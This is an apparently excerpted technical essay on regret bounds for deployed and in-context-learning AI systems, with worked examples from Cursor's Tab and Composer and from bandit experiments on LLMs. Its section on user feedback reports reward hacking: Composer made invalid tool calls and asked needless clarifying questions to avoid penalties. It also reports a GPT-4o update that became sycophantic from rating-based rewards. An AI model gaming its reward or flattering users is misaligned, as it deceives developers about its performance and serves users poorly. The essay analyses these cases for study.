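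The adversary has to know when the learner will update. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar for a learner that follows one of $n$ experts and sees all their losses in every round, but can switch only $K$ times. If the adversary has to fix the losses in advance, the best possible regret is of order $T\ln n/K$, up to logarithmic factors, until $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T\ln n}$, after which more switches don't improve the rate. With 16 experts and a million rounds, that happens at about 1,700 switches. A developer who constantly scores many candidate models but rarely changes the deployed one is in a similar position.

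Monitoring between releases matters even if the world changes only once. Suppose neither of two options gives any reward until, at a random moment, one of them starts to give a reward of 1 in every round. Esfandiari and colleagues show that a learner that sees results only at the end of each batch has an expected regret of at least $T/(4M)$ over $T$ rounds and $M$ batches, whatever batch sizes it chooses. For a million rounds and 20 batches, that is 12,500. Sima and colleagues' algorithm can do much better in its own setting because it monitors the losses in every round and can retrain soon after they rise. A log of errors is therefore valuable to a developer even in months without a release, but only if someone can tell which outputs were errors.

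### Choosing between frozen models

Retraining a network isn't the only way to update a deployed system. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) considers a writing assistant whose users correct its drafts. It treats a draft as worse the more the user edits it, and uses past edits to train four models. The first learns to imitate the corrected drafts, the second learns that users preferred them to the originals, the third learns to minimise the predicted amount of editing, and the fourth combines the first two methods.

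During use, all four models stay frozen and a bandit algorithm chooses between them. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{average cost so far} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}},$$

where $t$ counts the requests, $N$ counts how often the algorithm has used that model, and $\alpha$ here sets how much it explores. The second term makes a rarely used model look better than its record, so the algorithm keeps trying it until the evidence against it is strong.

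This takes almost no computation, so the system can update after every request. Standard bandit theory then gives sublinear regret relative to the best of the four models, provided that their average losses don't change. The four models are a weak comparator class, since they may all share a flaw. But in experiments with simulated users, this approach adapted well when the users at test time differed from those who had supplied the edits.

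### Two coding models that change within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained two of its models on live use at unusually short intervals. One is Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. They contrast their approach with that of most other providers, who release a new model only every few months.

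Tab learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the probability is above 25%.

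The training method, policy gradient, requires examples generated by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect data from it before updating the model again. Each cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours. If traffic is steady, the model handles about 33 million requests in a two-hour cycle.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% higher share of them. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. The main benefit would then be that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

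The other model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the checkpoint if it finds no significant decline.

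In a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The results suggest that the loop improved the product, but they don't measure regret, because the test compared Composer with another version of itself, not with the best fixed model in hindsight.

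Cursor uses live feedback to supplement ordinary training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model trained by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, in environments that imitate real sessions. A major reason to train on real use as well is that people are much harder to simulate than computers.

Over 30 days, a two-hour update cycle would give Tab 360 versions, and a five-hour cycle would give Composer 144. The adversarial rate $T/\sqrt{M}$ would then be about 0.05 per decision for Tab and 0.08 for Composer, on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignoring constants. It would be 0.5 for a developer who releases four versions in a year. These figures only illustrate the effect of the update rate, since neither system satisfies all the assumptions.

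| Assumption | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback arrives quickly | Yes, once the user accepts or rejects | Usually within an hour, later for long tasks |
| The distribution of inputs stays the same | No, but updates are frequent | No, but updates are frequent |
| One bad decision does little harm | Mostly, since users can ignore a suggestion | Less so, since the agent can run commands |
| The loss is convex in the weights | No | No |
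| The reward measures what matters | Roughly | Only in part |

Researchers are studying similar loops for other language models. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a cycle in which a model works in users' environments, the developer extracts lessons from the records and trains them into the weights, and users then receive the new version. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a small model improved after each of two updates on logs of feedback from simulated users.

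### What user feedback measures

Composer's training exposed two faults in its reward. One was that Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user for clarification instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns 0, but its reward sets a sensible threshold for showing a suggestion. Composer's reward did not discourage further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

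A low-regret learner would also have found both strategies, because they earned more of the reward that Cursor had specified. Faster updates only help the model find such a strategy sooner. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than on a simulated benchmark, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for faults that annoy users. But they state that their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it didn't until people at Cursor fixed it.

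Some faults don't annoy anyone at the time. Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to change a worse response into a better one and have some chance of arriving at the best one. That is reasonable for the tone of an email, but users can overlook a security hole in an assistant's code, just as paid raters can. They then make no edit, so the response is measured as having no fault. Because the code stays in the project, it also counts as a success by the measure Cursor used to test Composer.

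Users can also prefer responses that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small-scale comparison had seemed to like the new version.

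In this case, real users gave plenty of feedback, and a replacement was available within days. But the ratings measured how much people liked a reply, not whether it was honest or useful to them. More frequent updates wouldn't have corrected this, because each new version would have learned from the same kind of ratings.

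## In-context learning as regret minimisation with fixed weights

Retraining on user feedback improves a deployed model by changing its weights, but a network with fixed weights can also be an online learner if it responds to its history in the right way. Hedge's regret bound follows from its formula, whereas training determines how a network responds to its history, so a regret guarantee for the network has to be based on what training produces.

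Consider a network that predicts coin tosses. Training repeats three steps, which Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, describe for sequences in general:

1. Draw a task, here a coin with a random bias.
2. Generate a sequence from it, say 256 tosses.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to each toss, given the tosses before it.

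The coin changes with every sequence and nobody tells the network its bias, so the network does best by estimating it from the tosses so far. For the distribution of biases that Genewein and colleagues used, the best probability of heads after $n$ tosses with $c$ heads is $(c+\frac12)/(n+1)$. That is 0.5 before the first toss and about 0.77 after eight heads in ten. A network that has learned this rule keeps learning about each new coin after the developer freezes its weights, but it has to see the earlier tosses. Genewein and colleagues prove that a network without memory can't in general come close to the best predictor, however large it is.

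### Ten bits over any length

These results use log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is one bit for a probability of ½ and two bits for a probability of ¼.

Take a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and give hypothesis $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$, with weights that sum to 1. The Bayesian mixture assigns the sequence $x_{1:n}$ the probability

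$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

A Bayesian mixture predicts the next symbol by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by the hypothesis's probability given the data so far. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. The mixture first gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that the coin is the 80% one rises to 0.8, so the mixture gives another head a probability of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

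No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any one hypothesis $\mu$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 \mu(x_{1:n}) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the successive predictions. The mixture's regret against $\mu$ is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is 10 bits for a sequence of any length, even if an adversary chooses it.

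This argument also bounded Hedge's mix loss. Under log loss with $\eta=1$ and natural logarithms, the mix loss equals the blended prediction's loss, so the $\eta T/8$ term in Hedge's bound disappears and regret no longer grows with $\sqrt T$.

A hypothesis can also describe a switch from one coin to another partway through a run. If one of the two coins produces the first part of a run of 256 tosses and the other produces the rest, there are 510 possibilities, and a mixture over them has a regret of at most 9 bits against the correct one. If the bias can be any number, the list of hypotheses is infinite and regret grows with the number of tosses, but slowly. The formula $(c+\frac12)/(n+1)$ keeps it below $\frac12\log_2 n+1$ bits, which is about 7.6 bits after 10,000 tosses.

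Similar results hold for other losses if one of the hypotheses is true. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter considers a predictor that uses the mixture to choose actions, each with a bounded loss. As losses accumulate, the ratio of its total loss to that of a predictor that uses the true hypothesis tends to 1.

### A network in place of the mixture

On sequences from the training mix, the expected total log loss of any predictor $\rho$ exceeds the mixture's by the relative entropy $D(\xi\|\rho)$, which is zero only if the two predictors are the same. Training on log loss therefore pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. To match the mixture, the network must be able to represent it, and training must find the right weights. *Meta-learning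 of Sequential Strategies* (2019) is an early statement of this result, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) applies it to tasks generated by random computer programs.

In practice a trained network only comes close. If its log loss at token $t$ exceeds the mixture's by $\epsilon_t$, its regret is at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\epsilon_t.$$

A constant gap of 0.001 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 10,000 tokens, as much as the mixture's whole regret against 1,024 hypotheses, and the total keeps growing with each token. The table compares this gap with one that starts a hundred times as large and shrinks as the history gets longer.

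| Tokens | Exact mixture | Gap of 0.001 bits at every token | Gap of $0.1/\sqrt t$ bits at token $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 11 bits | 16 bits |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10 bits | 1,010 bits | 210 bits |

An approximation error that doesn't shrink makes regret linear. Average regret then tends to 0.001 bits per token instead of zero, so strictly speaking the network isn't a no-regret learner. This hardly matters over a context of 10,000 tokens, where 20 bits of regret is only 0.002 bits per token. It matters more for an agent that is supposed to run indefinitely.

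Genewein and colleagues measured the gap for small networks on binary sequences in which the coin changes without warning. They chose two kinds of sequence for which an exact Bayesian algorithm is known and fast enough to run. On sequences like those in training, the best runs of nearly every type of network had close to the lowest possible regret. But the networks had also learned when changes tend to happen in the training data, and they could no longer be expected to be optimal when the changes followed a different pattern. On one kind of data, the networks that had matched the exact algorithm most closely were the least robust to a different pattern. The networks were trained on sequences of 256 tosses, and when they were tested on sequences of up to 4,096, their regret relative to the exact algorithm kept rising, although their predictions remained reasonable.

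### How a small average gap can hide a failure

Training minimises the average gap over tasks, but the gap on one task can be very large even when the average is low. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely tasks and the network's average gap is 10 bits over 10,000 tokens. The entire gap could come from a single task, on which the network would lose 10,240 bits more than the mixture. If that task is to continue a fixed string of zeros and ones, the network would do about as badly as if it guessed every digit at random.

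Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that this pattern is general. They measure error by the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over the sequence. If the network's total gap is $\eta$ bits, replacing the mixture with the network adds at most $0.69\,\eta$ to the error on average over the training mix. But on a single task of prior weight $w$, it can add error of order $\eta/w$, and they construct cases where it does. In these cases, one task always begins with an opening that is rare in the training mix, and the network guesses at random for a long time after it. Training barely penalises this because the opening is so rare.

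Between these extremes, if no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the added error is of order $\log C + C\eta$. A developer who cares about a rare family of tasks can therefore improve the guarantee by training on it more often. If the family makes up a tenth of the training sequences, the second term is $10\eta$, however rare the family was before. This assumes that the network still achieves the same average gap on the new mix. Li and Teng leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training.

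### What more training and more examples can reduce

A network's error in context has two sources, since it may use the examples badly or the examples may not contain enough information. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate them exactly for regression tasks. A prompt contains inputs with noisy outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. The tasks come from several families, such as straight lines and curves. Under squared loss,

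$$\text{expected error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the error that even the exact predictor makes, because it is still uncertain about the task.

More examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance. The part due to uncertainty about which family the task belongs to shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided each example is, on average, evidence for the right family. The rest is no larger than the worst-case error of the best method designed for that family alone. In an experiment with two families, a small GPT-2-style network needed only a few examples to do nearly as well as a Bayesian predictor that was given the family.

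The Bayes gap depends on the network and its training. For a simplified transformer that pays equal attention to every example, Wakayama and Suzuki bound it, up to logarithmic factors, by a constant times

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network computes, $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ is the number of examples in each, $d$ is the dimension of an example, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the best prediction varies with the examples. A larger network reduces the first term, and more training data reduces the others. Once the developer freezes the weights, all of these numbers are fixed. Nothing in the bound suggests that the gap shrinks as a user supplies more examples, so it has the same effect as the constant gap in the table.

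They also show that the Bayes gap changes only moderately if the inputs in deployment come from a somewhat different distribution than those in training, assuming the mix of tasks stays the same.

### Why in-context learning appears and fades

This kind of learning doesn't require a special loss. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the usual next-token loss, summed over a sequence, is the length of a prequential code, which compresses data by encoding each item with a model fitted to all the items before it. A learner that needs fewer examples produces a shorter code, so the loss rewards fast learning. The network's frozen weights act as the learner, and its internal activity represents the model fitted so far.

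Elmoznino and colleagues based one of their tasks on the game Mastermind. The network is given guesses at a hidden code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6, with a score for each guess, and has to predict the score of the next one. There are about 1.7 million codes, so a mixture that weights them equally has a regret of at most 21 bits against a predictor that knows the code. Their networks didn't always learn this well. They could underfit the examples in their context or fail on new kinds of task.

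The next-token loss also rewards memorisation. If the same input appears often enough in training, a network can store its label in the weights and ignore the context. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that chooses, for each input, between a stored label and one copied from similar examples in the context. The stored label gets more accurate each time the input appears in training. Copying works straight away, but irrelevant examples in the context limit its accuracy. Suppose the stored label has a loss of $5/n$ after $n$ appearances and copying has a loss of 0.02. The stored label is then better than copying only once the input has appeared more than 250 times. In-context learning therefore appears when the training data contains many rare classes, and it can fade with further training as the model sees those classes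 more often.

Their paper includes a regret bound, but its rounds are training examples, so it does not limit regret within a context. Over all of training, the model's total loss exceeds that of the best set of stored labels by at most two sublinear terms, one for learning the labels and one for learning when to use them. Low regret in training may even increase regret within a context, because the training run can end in a network that no longer uses its context. If a label changes after release, such a network keeps giving the old one, even when the examples in its context show the new one. Chan and colleagues also reduced a small language model's ability to learn in context by fine-tuning it to memorise certain data, so the effect isn't confined to toy models.

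### From predictions to decisions

A predictor of coin tosses doesn't have to explore, but an agent in a bandit problem does. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to do this with ordinary supervised learning:

1. Draw a task, such as a bandit problem with five options.
2. Record some trials of the options, chosen by any method that has no inside knowledge of the task.
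3. Train the network to predict the best option from the record. The developer created the task and so knows the answer.

In use, the record starts empty. The network samples each action from its predicted distribution and adds the result to the record.

This makes the network explore without being trained to. When the record is short, several options could still be the best, and training on the log loss leads the network to assign each one the probability that it is the best, given the record. If that probability is 70% for option A and 30% for option B, the network tries B in 30% of such cases. This is Thompson sampling, which has known regret bounds.

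Lee and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the network fits the training distribution exactly. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, expected regret is then of order

$$C H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $C$ again limits how much more common any task is in use than in training. The earlier bound for an agent with a wrong prior contained the same kind of factor.

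The network can also do better than the method that gathered its data. When the reward depends on $d$ features of an option, the network's regret bound is of order $d\sqrt K$, even if the data come from a version of Thompson sampling that ignores the features. With $d = 10$ features, $A = 10{,}000$ options and $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, this is 1,000, while the bound for that version of Thompson sampling, $\sqrt{AK}$, is 10,000. The network can learn the role of the features from the labels.

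In tests with five options and 500 rounds, the network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard method that favours options it has rarely tried. The network also performed well at noise levels that were not in the training data. Another test used a dark room of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal, and the goals tested were not in the training data. Given records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, the network earned 61.5.

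*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this idealised exact fit. In a simple bandit problem, an exact Thompson sampler's choice shouldn't depend on the order of past results. Its current action probabilities should also equal the average of its future ones when it simulates the future from its own predictions. Networks trained by Lee and colleagues' method and two variants of it failed all the main tests of how they used past results. Making the architecture ignore order didn't solve the problem, because the networks still reacted to changes in individual rewards that left each option's average the same. The two variants, which could also predict rewards, failed all but two of the tests about future probabilities.

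Each of these tests used 5,000 cases, enough to detect deviations too small to matter much. One variant had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling in one type of problem. The network may therefore still be a good learner, but the evidence for that is its measured regret rather than the theorem, whose main assumption is false.

### When imitation is only approximate

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, drop the assumption of an exact fit. Their theory covers Lee and colleagues' method as well as algorithm distillation. If a network learns to imitate another algorithm from $n$ of its runs, each $T$ rounds long, the network's total reward differs from that algorithm's by at most

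$$cT^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of networks, and $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how badly the best network in the class represents the algorithm. More data reduces only the first term in the brackets.

The factor $T^2$ comes from compounding errors, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for copying an expert. Suppose the constant times the bracketed expression is 0.0001. Imperfect imitation then adds at most 1 to regret over 100 rounds and at most 100 over 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the limit is 10,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000 anyway when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

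Lin, Bai and Mei also prove that transformers can closely represent several standard algorithms. Distilling LinUCB, a version of UCB for options with $d$ features, gives a regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$ plus the imitation term. Because their bound on $\ln\mathcal N$ grows like $T^{3.5}$, the number of training runs needed to keep the imitation term as low as $\sqrt T$ grows like $T^{6.5}$, or $10^{13}$ for 100 rounds, before counting the other factors. That is probably far too pessimistic, since one version of Lee and colleagues' network learned to find the goal in the dark room from about 80,000 recorded episodes.

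If a different method gathered the training records, the bound also includes the square root of a distribution ratio, which can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the ratio by 1.1, its square root is about 117.

The effect of errors depends on how the task awards points. According to *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), if a network's action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of an algorithm's for every possible history, its expected score over $H$ steps differs from the algorithm's by at most $BH\epsilon$, where $B$ is the highest possible total score. With up to one point per step, $B$ equals $H$ and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. For a coding agent that gets a single point if the final program works, $B$ is 1, so an error of 0.001 over 50 steps changes the expected score by at most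 0.05. The analysis also allows feedback that isn't a reward, such as an error message. But agreement on every possible history is a very demanding condition. The paper proves that suitable weights exist for any fixed number of steps, but this does not mean that training will find them.

Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. Developers often don't know the best action even for their training tasks. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reduces the need for best-action labels by training the network on estimates of each action's long-term value. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound for environments that change during the task. This bound too requires a large enough network and enough training data.

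### Tasks outside the training mix

A frozen network can therefore have a bound on Bayesian regret, with the training mix as the prior. The bound limits regret within a task, on average over tasks like those in training, up to the context length. The limit on context length is enough by itself to make regret linear over a long deployment. For example, an exact mixture over 1,024 hypotheses that restarts every 10,000 tokens can lose 10 bits each time, which again comes to 0.001 bits per token.

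The other restrictions matter when a task comes from outside the mix. For example, a mixture over two coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time does badly on a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first outcome and 0.32 to the second, then returns to equal weights on the two coins and repeats the cycle. It loses 1.32 bits per toss on average, whereas it would lose 1 bit if it always predicted 50%, and a predictor that modelled the alternation would lose almost nothing. The mixture's regret bound still holds because both coins do just as badly on this sequence.

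A trained network lacks even the mixture's guarantee, which covers every sequence, because it resembles the mixture only on the kinds of sequence it trained on. Its training data would almost never have included a long alternating sequence. Given one, the network might pick up the pattern or do much worse than the mixture.

An agent that makes decisions also risks never discovering a better option. Suppose the fifth option was never the best one in any training task. A network trained by Lee and colleagues' method learns to give it a probability of almost zero. In a new task where the fifth option pays 0.8 and the others at most 0.5, the network may never try it. If so, it loses at least 150 over 500 rounds. In the regret bound, $C$ is infinite. UCB would try the fifth option in the first few rounds, because its guarantee covers each bandit problem separately. The network lacks that guarantee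 but learns faster on problems like those it was trained on.

The tests with new noise levels and new goals showed that the network can cope with tasks that aren't identical to those in training. Training on a wider range of tasks makes it less likely that $C$ is infinite. For a language model, however, nobody can calculate $C$ or the prior weight of a user's task, because nobody has a description of the training text as a list of tasks with probabilities. Post-training then changes the model, often to increase a reward rather than reduce log loss, so the argument that the model approximates a Bayesian mixture no longer applies directly. Evidence that a particular language model has low regret therefore has to come from experiments.

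## Measured regret of language-model agents

In most experiments of this kind, a program describes a bandit problem to a language model in plain text and asks it to pick an option. The program then draws a reward, adds it to the prompt and asks again. The model's weights stay frozen. Researchers compare the model's results with those of algorithms that have proven regret bounds.

### Five buttons

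Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four each gave it with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The baselines were UCB, Thompson sampling and Greedy, which always picks the button with the best average reward so far.

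With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 earned slightly more than UCB in the median run. But in half of its runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds, compared with 2% of runs for UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. During a suffix failure, the model earns on average 0.2 less per round than it would by pressing the best button. In a longer, 500-round test, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs had suffix failures, and its average reward fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

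The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and each button's average reward. Of its 40 runs of 200 rounds each, 3% ended in a suffix failure, and its reward was close to that of Thompson sampling. When a raw list of past rounds replaced the summary, the failure rate rose to 12%. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button instead of naming one, it had the opposite problem and kept pressing all five about equally often.

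A short program can produce this summary for five buttons, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that it may be hard to work out what to summarise in a more complicated task. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that GPT-4 could compete with UCB and Thompson sampling on two options whose success rates differed by at least 0.4, but struggled on harder problems where the difference was 0.2.

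### Testing for sublinear regret

In a bandit problem with fixed reward probabilities, a model can do well by estimating a few averages. The Hedge bound covers losses that change arbitrarily, and in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in that setting. In each round, the model gave a probability for each of two actions, then saw both losses, which ranged from 0 to 10. The losses were random or followed a trend or a wave. The baselines were follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), in a form equivalent to Hedge, and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), which adds random noise to each action's total loss so far and picks the action with the lowest result.

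No finite experiment can show directly that regret is sublinear, so they used two statistical tests.

- The trend test counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 18 falls in 24 steps would have a probability of about 1%.
- The regression test fits a curve of the form $t^b$ to total regret. An exponent $b$ below 1 suggests sublinear growth.

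Over 25 rounds, GPT-4 passed both tests on all four kinds of sequence, with exponents between 0.35 and 0.65. It sometimes had lower regret than the baselines. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B did worse, with most exponents above 0.9. The stronger models also usually had sublinear regret in repeated games against copies of themselves.

GPT-4o played for 500 rounds with a summary of past losses. On three of the four kinds of sequence, its regret exponent was about 0.85, while FTRL's was between 0.60 and 0.76. Each time the number of rounds doubles, regret per round falls by 10% with an exponent of 0.85 and by 24% with an exponent of 0.60.

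GPT-4 had mixed results on sequences designed to defeat a learner. Its regret was low on a version of the alternating losses that make following the leader fail, because it predicted the alternation. On a related sequence whose alternation stops partway through, GPT-4 did better than both baselines when given the raw history and much worse than both when given a summary. The reverse happened with the five buttons. Counts and averages contain everything relevant when the reward probabilities are fixed, but they omit the order of events, which matters when losses follow a pattern.

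GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed within 25 rounds on two other loss sequences. In one, the losses alternated, with some noise, and both models had exponents of about 2. In the other, the adversary saw the model's probabilities before assigning a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. A learner keeps regret low against such an adversary by keeping the probability of each action close to 50%. FTRL had an exponent of 0.51 on this sequence, and the two GPT-4 models had exponents of about 1.1.

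These tests can fail a learner with sublinear regret and pass one with linear regret. FTRL, whose regret is provably sublinear, had an exponent of 0.98 on the noisy alternating sequence and failed the trend test. The smaller loss in that sequence shrinks over time, so each mistake adds more loss than the last, and 25 rounds are too few for the proof to matter. A linear term can also be too small to detect in 25 rounds. If regret after $t$ rounds is $\sqrt t + 0.02t$, the linear term accounts for 0.5 of the total of 5.5 after 25 rounds, and for 20,000 of 21,000 after a million.

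### Why a language model might have low regret

Park and colleagues suggest an explanation based on human behaviour. They assume that the training text contains people's noisy reports of losses, followed by the action that was best given the true losses. Like Lee and colleagues' network, a model that fits such text perfectly will choose each action with the probability that it is the best one. If the true losses and the noise both follow normal distributions, this is equivalent to adding random noise to each action's total reported loss and picking the action with the smallest result. This rule is FTPL, which has a regret bound for arbitrary losses. Economists call it quantal response and use it to model how people make imperfect decisions.

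When Park and colleagues fitted the size of the noise to GPT-4's choices, the rule predicted its regret well on the random, trending and wave-like sequences. They call the explanation highly hypothetical, since nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data. It also doesn't fit the designed sequences. GPT-4 detected that losses alternated, which a rule that uses only total losses can't do, and a model that followed FTPL would have done better against the adaptive adversary. At best, the rule describes GPT-4's behaviour on sequences with neither a simple pattern nor an adversary.

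### Training on regret itself

A developer can also train a network to have low regret. The regret loss that Park and colleagues propose needs no examples of correct actions. It generates $N$ random sequences of losses, lets the network play each one, and computes the regrets $R_1,\dots,R_N$. The loss is then a weighted average that emphasises the worst sequences. In a simple version, the network minimises the expected value of

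$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j\,e^{kR_j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{kR_j}}.$$

If the regrets are 1, 2 and 3, this is 2 for $k=0$, about 2.6 for $k=1$ and about 2.99 for $k=5$. As $N$ and $k$ grow, it approaches the highest regret on any possible sequence.

In that limit, they prove that the trained network's worst-case regret is within order $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the lowest that any setting of its weights could achieve, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of training samples. Unlike a guarantee that depends on the training mix, this one covers every sequence of bounded losses. However, it assumes that training finds the best weights and that the random sequences include something close to the worst one. A game with two actions and 25 rounds has 50 losses, so even if each loss could only be high or low, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible sequences.

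A more concrete result applies to a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from their context. With $N=1$ and squared regret, the best possible weights make the network add up past losses and move its decision in the direction opposite to their sum. This is a version of FTRL for decisions that can be any point in a ball.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends this to probabilities over a fixed list of actions. It shows that the regret loss has zero gradient at certain weights where the network computes exactly the same probabilities as Hedge, with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The network therefore has Hedge's guarantee when frozen at these weights, but the proof doesn't show that training will end there.

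In experiments, transformers trained on the regret loss had exponents of 0.55 and 0.75 on the noisy alternating sequence where GPT-4 failed, but they also failed the trend test. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method for full language models, which is to let a model play, fine-tune it on the runs with the lowest regret, and repeat. No theorem about Hedge covers the resulting model, so its regret again has to be measured.

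### Lower average regret from greedier play

Training on bandit problems reduces average regret. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights on five-option problems lasting 50 rounds, then tested them over 300 rounds. They used supervised fine-tuning on UCB's decisions and written-out calculations, and reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward: the bandit's own payouts, a score based on the regret of each choice, and a point for every choice that matched UCB's. The table gives results for the larger model on 64 problems like those in training.

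| Learner | Average reward over 300 rounds | Rounds with the best-looking option | Runs that never chose the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 96% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning on payouts | 1.01 | 92% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning on regret | 1.01 | 96% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning to match UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 9% |
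| UCB | 1.04 | 95% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

All four kinds of training made the model perform about as well as the standard algorithms. They also made it choose the option with the best average so far much more often, and in some runs it abandoned the best option for good. The highest failure rate among the trained models was 9%, which is only six runs, compared with three for UCB, so the evidence for a difference from the untrained model is stronger than the evidence for a difference from UCB.

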